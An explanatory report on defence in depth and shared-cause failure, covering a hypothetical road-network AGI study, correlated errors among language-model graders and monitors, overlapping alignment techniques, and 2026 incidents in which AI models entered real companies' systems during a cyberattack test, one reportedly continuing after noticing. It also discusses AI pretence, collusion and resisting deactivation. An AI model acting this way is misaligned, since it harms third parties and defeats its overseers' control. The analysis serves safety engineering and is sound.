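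McLean and colleagues present as a core finding that neither MILTON nor the road system can improve without key information. They link 362 of the 363 risks to lost learning or improvement in MILTON, the roads or both. This finding follows largely from their method, which works by withholding information, because almost any withheld information could have helped somebody improve something. The individual rows are more useful, since an engineer can turn each one into a requirement about what data must reach whom.

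### Risks outside the stated goals

In most of the published examples of MILTON leaving human control, its controllers do not receive some information. They may not see its plans, its behaviour, the reasons for its decisions or the scenarios it simulates before acting. McLean and colleagues conclude that controllers need to see what the AI is aware of and what it intends, and call this a critical design requirement.

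In a contrasting example, the people managing MILTON fail to pass on its objective functions, the formal statement of what it should achieve, and MILTON may then pursue goals of its own. The missing message alone does not lead to that outcome, since a machine without instructions might stop, so the analyst also needs a theory of how an AGI would behave. McLean and colleagues cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argues that a sufficiently intelligent agent will seek resources and resist deactivation whatever its main goal. Readers who reject that argument can still use these rows to see where people would no longer know what MILTON is doing, but the rows are not evidence that it would try to escape.

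Public relations turned out to be more important than one would expect from the stated goals. It connects to all the other tasks, and 73 of the risks could damage it. If the public does not hear how MILTON is performing, they may stop trusting it, and the government may have to remove it.

McLean and colleagues also worried about how MILTON might use its channels to the public. In their model, it has no direct connection to cyclists, motorcyclists and pedestrians, so it has to influence them through apps, social media and news media. They suggest that it could come to see human drivers as an obstacle to safety and might use these channels to turn opinion against them. It might also push insurers to raise those drivers' premiums. Breaking links would not reveal these scenarios, because every link in them works. The researchers thought of them while interpreting the networks, so an analyst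 who only filled in the tables could overlook some of the most serious dangers.

### The combat aircraft

In *When tomorrow comes*, the same eight researchers (Salmon, McLean and colleagues, 2024) applied the broken-links method to an imagined uncrewed combat aircraft that an AGI would control. They combined this method with a second one, which breaks parts of a description of the system's purposes and functions. They sorted the results into five categories of risk: sub-optimal performance, goal alignment, super-intelligence, over-control and enfeeblement.

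They judged that existing defence design processes could manage most of the risks from poor performance, but goal alignment and super-intelligence were new to conventional safety management. In *Summoning the demon*, Read and Salmon reach a similar conclusion about an aircraft of this kind. They think the most critical risks arise when the AI pursues its goals at the expense of other values, or becomes so intelligent that people can no longer manage it.

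The aircraft study is another reason not to rank groups of risks by how many risks they contain. The largest groups in the road study are failures of safety and efficiency, and many of these are ordinary performance problems that a backup data link or a completeness check could reduce. If the researchers' judgement about the aircraft also holds for roads, the greatest danger lies in much smaller groups, such as the 21 risks of MILTON leaving human control. However, the aircraft study does not independently support that view, because the two studies share their authors, one of their methods and an imagined AGI.

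### Three groups of controls

Paul Salmon, a co-author of both studies, and his colleagues sort the controls that AGI would need by where they act. The project page, University of the Sunshine Coast's *Managing the risks posed by Artificial General Intelligence*, lists three groups:

- Controls on designers and developers are meant to ensure that they create safe systems. The page gives no examples.
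- Controls built into the AI include common sense, morals, operating procedures and rules for making decisions.
- Controls in the surrounding system include regulation, codes of practice, monitoring, maintenance and infrastructure.

The crash-data link shows how the groups could work together. The state could refuse to accept MILTON until its developer had shown that it reports all crashes, including those it caused. MILTON's operating rules could require it to send the data every day. The state could also keep its own crash records and compare them with MILTON's. These examples are hypothetical, but they show why the rule inside MILTON should not be the only control, because a control that depends on the AI may fail when the AI is the source of the problem. McLean and colleagues warned in their 2021 review that early controls may stop working once an AGI redesigns itself.

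The project page describes a three-year programme, funded by the Australian Research Council, to design and test controls in each group and write guidelines for their use. It reports no results. The road study calls for "a diverse set of systemic controls" and suggests some, such as complete training data, limits on how MILTON may prioritise its tasks, and human oversight. It does not test any of these controls or describe any in enough detail to build.

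*Managing the risks of artificial general intelligence* (Salmon, Baber and colleagues, 2023) recommended working with AGI developers and bringing human factors research into every stage of an AGI's life. The paper reported little evidence that human factors research was influencing AGI development programmes at the time. The 2024 aircraft study still described controls on developers, controls inside the AI and controls in the wider system as work to be done.

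### Gaps in the controls on existing roads

The team's most concrete findings concern the surrounding system and come from a study of existing roads. In *Managing the risks associated with technological disruption in the road transport system*, Read, McLean and colleagues (2023) drew a control structure for new technology on Australian roads. The team later used this structure in building MILTON. It runs from international bodies and parliaments to drivers and pedestrians, with one side covering how people design and build a technology and the other covering how they operate it.

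Ten outside experts from government, research and industry checked the diagram in a two-hour workshop, which makes it better grounded than the MILTON networks. To prompt discussion, the researchers asked them to consider highly automated vehicles and cameras that detect drivers using phones. Three of the researchers then used their own judgement to list gaps, drawing on their knowledge, the experts' remarks, and published control structures for aviation, rail, construction and a military missile exercise.

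Some of the gaps were missing controls. Australia had no independent road safety regulator, although other safety-critical industries commonly have one. Driver licensing did not cover the skills needed to use an automated vehicle. No process required manufacturers to disclose dangers they had found but could not remove. If a company learned in testing that its cameras recognised objects less reliably in certain weather, it did not have to tell governments, retailers or buyers. Read and colleagues suggest requiring companies to share such limitations, so that a road authority could put up warning signs where the technology is unreliable.

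There were also gaps in feedback. Nobody systematically tracked how owners modified automated systems after purchase, or how other road users changed their behaviour around them. If cyclists learned that driverless cars always stop, they might start pulling out in front of them, which would be dangerous when the next car had a human driver. Read and colleagues knew of no country that could monitor such changes continuously. AI could analyse the necessary data, but people would have to accept more surveillance.

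The national transport safety investigator could examine aviation, rail and shipping accidents on its own initiative, but not road crashes. Read and colleagues recommend an independent investigator for roads as well, because existing crash reports are unlikely to show how an automated vehicle's design contributed. Such a body could also give a state government the independent crash data it would need to check reports from a system like MILTON.

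## Layers of protection and shared causes of failure

A state that kept its own crash records could use them to check MILTON's reports, provided the two sets of figures did not come from the same roadside cameras. This would be an example of *defence in depth*, the use of several successive layers of protection so that one failure does not cause harm. When the British flight-plan system shut down in 2023, its backup ran the same search on the same plan and shut down too. This was a *common-cause failure*, in which several layers or components fail for the same reason.

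### Five levels at a nuclear plant

Nuclear engineers had used defence in depth for a long time before they divided it into levels. Yllera (2017), in *Assessment of Defence in Depth*, traces the present scheme to a 1988 report by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). NEI Magazine, a nuclear trade journal, lists the aims of the five levels, shown here with typical examples:

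1. Prevent departures from normal operation, for example through cautious design and good materials.
2. Detect and control departures that occur anyway, as when a control system lowers the reactor's power.
3. Prevent damage to the reactor core, for example with emergency cooling after a pipe breaks.
4. Limit the consequences of an accident, for example with a sealed building around the reactor.
5. Limit the harm from any radioactive release, for example by evacuating people nearby.

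The scheme covers both equipment and the way staff work, during shutdowns as well as at full power. The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) describes a method for checking it, in which assessors list what could challenge a plant's safety functions and how each challenge could arise.

The levels can still depend on the same things. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and a tsunami then disabled all but one of its backup diesel generators. Emergency cooling needed electricity, and so did many of the instruments and valves that operators used to protect the buildings around the reactors. Three reactors melted down. The plant's owner had underestimated how high the water could rise, and that mistake weakened both the third and fourth levels.

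### The Swiss cheese model

The British psychologist James Reason created the best-known picture of defence in depth. He drew each layer as a slice of Swiss cheese, with holes for its weaknesses. Some holes open when a pilot or nurse makes a mistake. Others are what Reason called latent conditions, such as a poor design or a staffing decision that managers made years earlier. The holes change in size and position, partly because layers weaken gradually in daily use. An accident happens when the holes line up.

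Critics complain that the picture is vague. It does not define a hole or explain how to find one in advance, yet after an accident an investigator can nearly always find one in every slice. It also encourages investigators to look for ever more distant management failings, and Reason himself later suggested that this search had sometimes gone too far. His defenders reply that he offered the picture to explain an idea, not as a method of analysis.

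Leveson makes the more serious criticism that all models of this type leave out how real layers affect one another. For example, the shutdown that kept false flight data from British controllers also created the danger of too much traffic.

### What a shared cause does to the arithmetic

Suppose a layer of protection fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If two such layers fail independently, both will fail together once in every 10,000 times (100 × 100).

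Karl Fleming, an American nuclear engineer, proposed a simple correction for shared causes in the 1970s, known as the beta-factor model. Let *p* be the chance that a layer fails on demand, and let *β* be the fraction of its failures that come from a cause that defeats every layer at once. The chance that all *n* layers fail together is then approximately

*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.01 and *β* = 0.1, the shared part is 0.001. The separate part for two layers is 0.009 × 0.009, or 0.000081. The total is 0.001081, or about once in 925 demands, more than ten times as often as if the layers failed independently.

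| Layers | All fail together, if independent | All fail together, if a tenth of failures have a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 999 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

A third layer barely helps, and no number of similar layers can bring the failure rate below once in 1,000. Keeping two layers and halving the fraction of failures that have a shared cause, from a tenth to a twentieth, lowers the rate to about once in 1,700.

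The model assumes that all the layers are equally reliable, that a shared cause always defeats them all, that their other failures are independent, and that *β* stays the same when engineers add a layer. Real shared causes often defeat only two layers out of three, and more elaborate models allow for that. Engineers can estimate *β* for pumps and valves from operating records, but new AI controls have no such records. The model also treats demands as random, but an attacker, or an AI system that works around obstacles, may look for a weakness that all the layers share.

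### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Running a second copy of a program does not protect against errors in the code, because both copies contain them. In N-version programming, separate teams instead write programs to the same specification, and a voting mechanism selects the majority answer. This method relies on independently written programs also failing independently.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who later developed STPA, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and each version ran a million tests. Most versions were very reliable, but two or more failed together on 1,255 of the tests. This was far more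 than independent failures would explain, and the researchers rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level. They limit this conclusion to the particular problem they set, in a passage that the engineer Ganssle quotes on his blog.

Supporters of N-version programming criticized Knight and Leveson's study. The two researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of these critics had misdescribed the experiment. Voting is still useful despite their finding, because it removes errors that only one version makes.

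In 1985, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published a mathematical explanation of why versions of a program can fail together even when their programmers work separately. The programmers are all solving the same problem, and the inputs that are hard for one tend to be hard for the others. Suppose every version handles 99 per cent of inputs correctly and has a one-in-two chance of failing on each of the rest. Each version then fails on one input in 200. If these failures were independent, two versions would fail together on one input in 40,000. Instead, they fail together on a quarter of the hard inputs, or one input in 400.

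Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot justify the assumption that failures are independent when the required failure rate is extremely low. Observing a failure that happens once in a billion hours would require running a program for over 100,000 years.

### One sensor on the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX's engines were larger and further forward than those of earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added a flight-control function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that automatically pushed the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one on any given flight.

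On 29 October 2018, that sensor gave false readings on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft crashed into the sea. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019 after a similar false reading. The two accidents killed 346 people.

Boeing had counted on the pilots as the next layer, assuming they would recognise the movement as a known type of fault and within seconds switch off the motor causing it. But the false reading from a single sensor that started the movement also weakened this protection, because it set off a stall warning and alerts about speed and altitude that the crews had to interpret while the nose was dropping. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in September 2019 that Boeing had not examined how pilots would respond to all these alerts at once.

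After the redesign, MCAS compares both sensors and stays off for the rest of the flight if they disagree, because two sensors cannot show which of them is wrong. Boeing also limited MCAS to one push for each event, and to a force that pilots can overcome with the control column. These limits help even if both sensors give the same false reading.

### When an extra layer adds danger

The American political scientist Scott Sagan argued that redundancy can create hazards. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993) he studied near accidents with US nuclear weapons, and in a 2004 article he asked whether more guards would make nuclear sites safer. He described three ways additional protection can backfire.

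An added safeguard can introduce a new way for a system to fail. If each guard has a one-in-1,000 chance of being willing to help a thief, a site with ten guards has about a one-in-100 chance of having at least one who would. At the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan in 1966, a metal plate that designers had added as a safety measure came loose, blocked the flow of coolant and caused some of the fuel to melt.

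People may also work less carefully when they expect a colleague to catch their mistakes. Finally, managers may use up the safety margin, for example by running a process faster because it now has a backup.

Todd La Porte, a political scientist at Berkeley, wrote the best-known reply. He and his colleagues had studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and other hazardous operations with few accidents. Sagan had presented their work as an optimistic alternative to Perrow's theory. La Porte objected in 1994 that they had described how certain organisations achieve reliability and never claimed that redundancy guarantees it. In their account, overlapping checks on a carrier's deck work because crews train constantly and junior sailors can stop a landing they think is unsafe. These practices would also reduce the carelessness that worried Sagan.

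Both sides rely on case studies, but a near accident is ambiguous evidence because it shows that some layers failed and another held. Sagan did not oppose redundancy in general, and his three mechanisms are most useful as questions to ask about a particular proposal. For example, a second engine doubles the chance that an aircraft will have an engine failure but lets it keep flying on the other engine, whereas a second guard with keys to a vault may double the chance of a theft.

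### Language models that make the same mistakes

Knight and Leveson's question also applies to language models, which developers now use to check the work of other language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. Among 71 models from Stanford's Helm leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected from random choice. Among 349 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard, the rate was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent expected from random choice.

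Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors with one another, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Developers who replace a checking model with a more accurate one may therefore get fewer errors overall, but a larger share of the remaining errors could be ones the checked model also makes.

This matters when one model grades another, because the grader marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. They also simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, whereas random rankings would have left out 0.3 per cent. Some of the applicants without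 interviews were presumably a poor fit, so shared errors do not explain the whole gap.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more agreement. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the vote did not show which one. If 15 models were each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right more than 99 per cent of the time.

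Some of the agreement between models comes from faulty tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 models in its sample got wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same answer, and the paper attributes such agreement to flaws in the test. When the answer key is wrong, models that answer correctly appear to share an error.

These percentages describe which wrong answer two models choose when both are wrong, which matters for voting and grading, but none of them is a value of *β*. A developer who uses two models to watch for dangerous behaviour, and needs only one to notice it, has to know how often both miss the same case, which multiple-choice leaderboards were not designed to measure.

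Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun using language models to generate many versions of a program, now that each version costs so little. If the models tend to make the same mistakes, the versions could share even more faults than those written by Knight and Leveson's students.

### Alignment techniques with the same weak points

Alignment techniques are methods for building or training an AI so that it does not cause harm. No developer has one that works reliably, so several combine techniques. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) asked how much protection such a combination can give. If ten techniques each fail one time in ten, the chance that all of them fail is one in ten billion when the failures are independent, but one in ten when the techniques always fail together.

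Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven conditions under which a technique might fail:

- Safety costs more than developers will pay.
- AI abilities become extreme or grow in sudden leaps.
- A model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' aims.
- AI systems collude with one another.
- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave widely.
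- Judging a piece of work is about as hard as doing it.
- A model behaves well in training but dangerously in new situations.

The table gives the ratings from the paper's own summary.

| Technique | What developers do | Where it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Reward answers that human raters prefer | Leaps in ability, pretence, narrow training, hard judgements, new situations |
| AI feedback | Let an AI rate the answers against written principles | As for human feedback, and collusion |
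| Weak-to-strong training | Train a strong model under a weaker supervisor | As for human feedback, and collusion |
| Debate | Have two AIs argue in front of a human judge | Leaps in ability, collusion, narrow training, hard judgements, new situations; cost unclear |
| Representation engineering | Find and change the patterns inside a model that represent ideas such as honesty | Pretence, new situations |
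| Scientist AI | Build an AI that explains and answers questions but pursues no goals | Cost; leaps in ability and collusion unclear |
| Iterated amplification | Have a person split hard tasks among weaker AIs, then train on the results | Cost, new situations |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are the three techniques easiest to add to current training methods, but they share five weak points, so a developer who combines them gets much less than three layers of protection. Debate and representation engineering share only one weak point, new situations, so the pair looked promising to Dung and Mai. However, nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading model.

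They recommend that researchers often favour a technique with unusual weaknesses over a more reliable one that fails where other techniques do. The beta-factor figures support this advice. If a layer fails once in 100 demands, adding a similar layer reduces joint failures to one in 925 demands, while adding an unrelated layer reduces them to one in 1,000, even if that layer fails once in ten demands.

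The two authors based the ratings on their own judgement and call the analysis exploratory. Some ratings are debatable even on the paper's own account. For example, the summary lists iterated amplification as not prone to pretence or collusion, while the text suggests it may be prone to both. Two techniques can also share a weak point without failing on the same occasion. The study did not cover monitoring, safety tests or governance, which may well have different weaknesses from training methods.

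### One contractor behind several incidents

Safety tests can also share a cause of failure if several developers use the same tester. Irregular is a contractor that measures how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks before developers release them. On 5 August 2026, Meta said that one of its models had entered another company's systems during an Irregular test (Gold, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, CNN, 2026). In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a May test, also with Irregular (ETV Bharat, *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents. All of these were separate from the July breach of the AI platform Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models themselves broke out of a test environment.

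Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces its customers' disclosures to a single test scenario. Staff had invented a company for the models to attack, and its name happened to match a real internet address. The test environment also had internet access that it should not have had. In a few runs, models mistook the real company for part of the exercise, much as the flight-plan software had mistaken Devil's Lake for Deauville.

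In principle, the test had several layers of protection. Staff checked invented names, the network was supposed to be closed, the models could have held back, and people could have spotted the problem in the logs. But the belief that the test couldn't reach anything real undermined more than one of these layers. OpenAI (2026) said its models had been told they had no internet access, so they had less reason to hold back. The logs were hard to monitor because a test of cyberattacks is supposed to produce suspicious activity. Irregular said the problem occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations.

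Irregular told the developers in late July, and the developers informed the public separately over seven weeks. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) argues that the separate disclosures changed how people understood the events. One faulty test environment is a supplier management problem, whereas four laboratories independently losing control of their models would raise concerns about what the models can do.

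That reading may go too far. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, noted that Irregular's account examines only one of the three incidents Anthropic described, and quoted a critic who accused the company of obscuring the deeper issue. The models also behaved differently in the same environment. Google says Gemini stopped by itself in all three cases, but ETV Bharat reports that Anthropic's model continued after it realised it was accessing real companies. If both accounts are right, the models' restraint was a partly independent layer of protection, although it did not prevent the initial entry.

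If one contractor gives four developers reassuring reports, an outsider should not count the reports as four independent checks, because one wrong assumption in the contractor's set-up could affect all four.

### Making layers more independent

The 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama is one of the clearest cases for physically separating safety systems. A worker using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to cable insulation. The fire damaged more than 1,600 cables, including those of several emergency cooling systems. US regulators afterwards required nuclear plants to keep the cables of duplicate safety systems apart or to put fire barriers between them.

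Separation in maintenance works in a similar way. In 1983, all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines jet lost oil after mechanics fitted the same part to each without its seals. The crew restarted one engine and landed safely. US rules now generally bar airlines from having the same mechanic do the same job on both engines of a twin-engine aircraft before flights far from an airport. Both cases show how a shared cause can arise, but neither shows how many failures the new rules have prevented.

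Studies of Knight and Leveson's programs and Kim and colleagues' language models suggest that using different designs helps less than people once hoped. In both studies, separately developed systems made errors that were not independent. Airbus has used two types of flight-control computer, with different hardware and software, since the A320 entered service in 1988. Its safety record is good, but nobody knows how much the difference between the computers has contributed. Layers that differ more fundamentally are more promising in principle. The breaker lock in the hypothetical control room does not share the AI system's training errors. But the two could still fail together if both used the same outdated permit data, so designers also have to give layers separate sources of information.

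The proposals for shared suppliers are recent and untested. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* suggests that testers keep a dated record of the configuration behind every run. If a configuration proved faulty, they would have to notify every customer whose runs used it, no matter whose test revealed the fault. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that three US agencies published voluntary practices on 16 October 2026, including a monitored gateway for all network traffic and independent outside auditors. The gateway would have directly addressed the open connection at Irregular, provided that different people configured the test and the gateway.

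Engineers can also measure how far the layers' failures depend on each other by running every layer on the same difficult cases and counting how often all of them fail. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each grading model against verified answers for every model it grades. This works for fairly common failures but can miss rare ones. At Irregular's upper figure of one incident in 10,000 simulations, a developer who ran 3,000 simulations would have about a three-in-four chance of seeing no incidents.

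## Stopping a local failure from spreading

A failure can spread to a system whose own layers of protection are sound, because infrastructures depend on one another. On 18 July 2001, a freight train derailed and caught fire in a tunnel under Baltimore. The fire melted fibre-optic cables, slowing internet traffic, and a water main above the tunnel broke and flooded nearby streets.

### Four kinds of dependence

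Steven Rinaldi, James Peerenboom and Terrence Kelly sorted such connections into four kinds in *Identifying, Understanding, and Analyzing Critical Infrastructure Interdependencies* (2001):

- Physical dependence means that one infrastructure needs material or energy from another. Railway signals need electricity, and a coal-fired power station needs trains to bring its coal.
- Digital dependence, which they call "cyber", means that one infrastructure needs information that arrives over a network. Air traffic controllers need radar data from distant sites.
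- Geographic dependence means that a single local event can damage several infrastructures because they are close together, like the railway, the cables and the water main in Baltimore.
- Logical dependence covers every other link, and usually runs through human decisions. When a railway line closes, its passengers drive instead and the roads jam.

A control that removes one kind of dependence can leave another in place. A second data cable reduces digital dependence on the first, but a digger may still be able to cut both. In September 2025, two cut cables disabled the primary and secondary data paths to the centre that handles radar for Dallas's airports, according to a letter from American Airlines quoted in CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop*. Flights at both main airports stopped for about five hours.

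Two systems can also depend on each other. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, power cuts stopped some natural gas production equipment, which left gas-fired power stations with less fuel. Logical dependence is probably the easiest to overlook, because there is no cable or contract to show that it exists.

### A branching model of cascades

The simplest model of a cascade assumes that each failure causes *R* further failures on average. One initial failure then leads to *R* failures in the next round, *R*² in the round after that, and so on. If *R* is below 1, the expected total is

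1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + … = 1/(1 − *R*)

If *R* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the cascade may continue until nothing is left to fail. The last column of the table adds the assumption that further failures follow a Poisson distribution, the usual choice when many unlikely events could each happen independently.

| *R* | Expected total failures | Cascades that end with the first failure |
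|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% |

Lowering *R* from 0.99 to 0.9 prevents 90 failures on average, while lowering it by the same amount from 0.5 to 0.41 prevents only about 0.3. But operators may not know how high *R* is in their system. Even at 0.99, more than a third of cascades stop immediately, so someone who has seen only a few small incidents can easily believe that failures do not spread.

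The model treats all failures as equally serious and ignores where they happen. It ignores the time between failures, although an *R* of 0.9 is far less dangerous when they are a week apart and engineers can make repairs in between. It also assumes that *R* stays constant, but this may not hold in practice. Ian Dobson, an American power engineer, estimated the spread of line outages from a utility's records and found that it grew stronger as a cascade went on, presumably because each lost line leaves the others with more power to carry.

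### Twenty-four seconds in Spain

The blackout of 28 April 2025 shows how quickly *R* can change. It began with a voltage problem. Grid operators control voltage largely through *reactive power*, the part of an alternating current that flows back and forth without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, while lightly loaded lines tend to raise it.

At 12:03, an unusual oscillation started in the Spanish grid and swung the voltage up and down for more than four minutes, according to a summary of the government inquiry by Enlit, an energy trade site. Operators damped the oscillation with measures that the French and Spanish grid companies had agreed in advance. The measures worked, but they also reduced the load on transmission lines, which raised the voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors,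 which absorb reactive power, because voltage was low during the oscillation.

According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), generators producing 355 megawatts disconnected in Granada at 12:32:57, followed by another 727 megawatts in Badajoz at 12:33:16 and 928 megawatts across five provinces one second later. Losing generators that had been absorbing reactive power raised the voltage, which caused more of them to disconnect. By 12:33:21, Spain had lost its alternating-current connections to France and Morocco. More than 50 million people lost electricity, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

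Several conditions had brought *R* close to 1 before the first generator disconnected. Spain allowed its highest-voltage lines to reach 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, leaving little margin before generators would disconnect. Many generators had protection settings that did not follow the rules or did not suit the grid's needs. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, so they did not respond when the voltage rose.

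Red Eléctrica (2025), which runs the Spanish grid, pointed to generators that had failed to provide the voltage control that regulations required. The panel also found that some conventional generators had not met the requirements, but added that the requirements did not specify how fast a generator should respond, and that generators faced no penalty for missing them. Red Eléctrica had an obvious interest in who was held responsible. The panel included a Red Eléctrica expert, but people from the Austrian and Hungarian grid companies led it, and it did not assign liability.

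Both reject the popular explanation that the grid had too little *inertia*, the tendency of heavy spinning generators to resist changes in frequency. According to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, the panel concluded that even much more inertia would not have kept the Spanish and Portuguese grids synchronized with the rest of Europe.

### Spare capacity and the N−1 rule

Grid operators protect against cascades mainly through the *N−1 rule*, which requires a grid with *N* components to stay within its limits after losing any one of them. If two lines can each carry 100 megawatts, operators may send only 100 megawatts over the pair, so that either line could carry the whole load if the other failed. Computers simulate the loss of each important line, transformer and generator every few minutes. When a simulated loss would overload something, operators change the flows before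 anything fails.

The rule focuses on single losses to limit both cost and the number of cases to prepare for. A grid with 1,000 components has 1,000 possible single losses but 499,500 possible pairs, and preparing for every pair would leave much more equipment idle. Operators therefore usually prepare for selected combinations, such as the loss of two lines on the same towers.

The N−1 rule covers one loss at a time, but on the day of the blackout Spain's grid lost several groups of generators within 20 seconds. A simulation also depends on describing correctly how each generator responds, and investigators found many incorrect protection settings. An operator can therefore pass the N−1 test and still have an *R* close to 1 for a disturbance the test does not include.

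### Shedding load and splitting the grid

When demand exceeds supply, generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls. If it falls too far, the generators disconnect to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse. *Automatic load shedding* interrupts this process by cutting off some customers. In continental Europe, relays normally start doing this when the frequency drops from 50 hertz to 49. They disconnect customers in blocks because there is no time to choose them individually.

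Load shedding activated in both Spain and Portugal, but ENTSO-E found that it could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage, in which falling frequency was a late symptom. Disconnecting customers can even raise the voltage further, because the lines carry less power. ENTSO-E's panel recommended that countries update their load-shedding plans to cope with fast voltage changes. In areas with rooftop solar panels, a relay that cuts off a neighbourhood at midday may also remove more generation than demand.

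*Islanding* divides a grid into parts that can run separately. Relays open the connecting lines when the two sides fall out of step. On 28 April, this kept the disturbance out of nearly all the rest of Europe, although a small area of France near the border lost power briefly. It did not prevent the blackout in Spain and Portugal. An island keeps running only if its own generation can match demand and hold the voltage steady without support from the rest of the grid.

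Engineers then used islands to restore power. They started generators that need no outside supply, built small working grids around them and connected these grids. Some first attempts failed, but Spain had eight islands by 15:30, according to Power Peak Digest. Portugal's transmission grid was fully working again at 00:22 the next morning and Spain's at 04:00.

### Releasing software in stages

A faulty update can reach millions of computers before anyone notices. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent customers a file that described new ways to recognise attacks. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows machines had crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments.

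According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the new detection rules had 21 fields, but the program on customers' machines supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Earlier files had allowed any value in the last field, so the program never tried to read the missing one. The July file required a specific value there, so the program read past the end of its data. Because it ran deep inside Windows, the error crashed the whole machine. CrowdStrike's checking software had passed the file because it was also designed for 21 values.

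In a *staged release*, a company sends an update to a small group first, watches the results and continues only if they are good. If CrowdStrike had started with one in 100 of the affected machines, about 85,000 would have crashed. The fault appeared almost immediately, so even a short pause would have revealed it. CrowdStrike already let customers delay new versions of its main program, but it sent these detection files to everybody at once because they were meant to counter new attacks quickly. It has since introduced staged release for them too. However, this leaves the last customers to receive a file exposed to a new attack for longer.

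Staged release limits the damage from a fault only if the fault appears in the early group while someone is watching. It does not change the fault itself or how machines depend on the company.

### The router in Arkansas

Those two conditions were missing on 13 November 2026, when the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the agency's telecommunications network, had been replacing old copper lines with fibre and installing new routers. The company says 69 new routers are in operation, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*.

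Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, told Congress that a technician tried to install a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October and gave up. The technician returned on 13 November and had trouble again because the fibre line had a fault he did not know about, but he forced the installation through. The router then set off a flood of messages on the backup copper line, which was meant to keep the site connected, and the flood spread through that line to the rest of the network.

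The FAA counted about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* in Military & Aerospace Electronics. Radar and radio signals became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that control high-altitude traffic, although some continued to work throughout. The agency found no evidence of a cyberattack.

Bedford called his findings preliminary, and the other accounts do not quite agree with them. L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router and said it had asked the manufacturer to change the software. The manufacturer's owner, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, said it had received no such request, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026). Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the router was sound but L3Harris had configured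 it badly. He has asked his department's inspector general to investigate the contractor and audit the FAA's oversight of it, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*. All the accounts agree that work on one router led to a flood of messages.

AVweb's *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that a senator asked why this installation had failed after 68 others had caused no incident. Part of the answer is statistical. A fault that occurs in one installation in 100 has about an even chance of not appearing in the first 68, yet L3Harris expects to convert more than 3,600 routers. The earlier sites may also have lacked the combination of a bad fibre line, a forced installation and a working copper backup. Duffy acknowledged that monitoring of the network had been inadequate, so a warning sign at an earlier site might have gone unnoticed.

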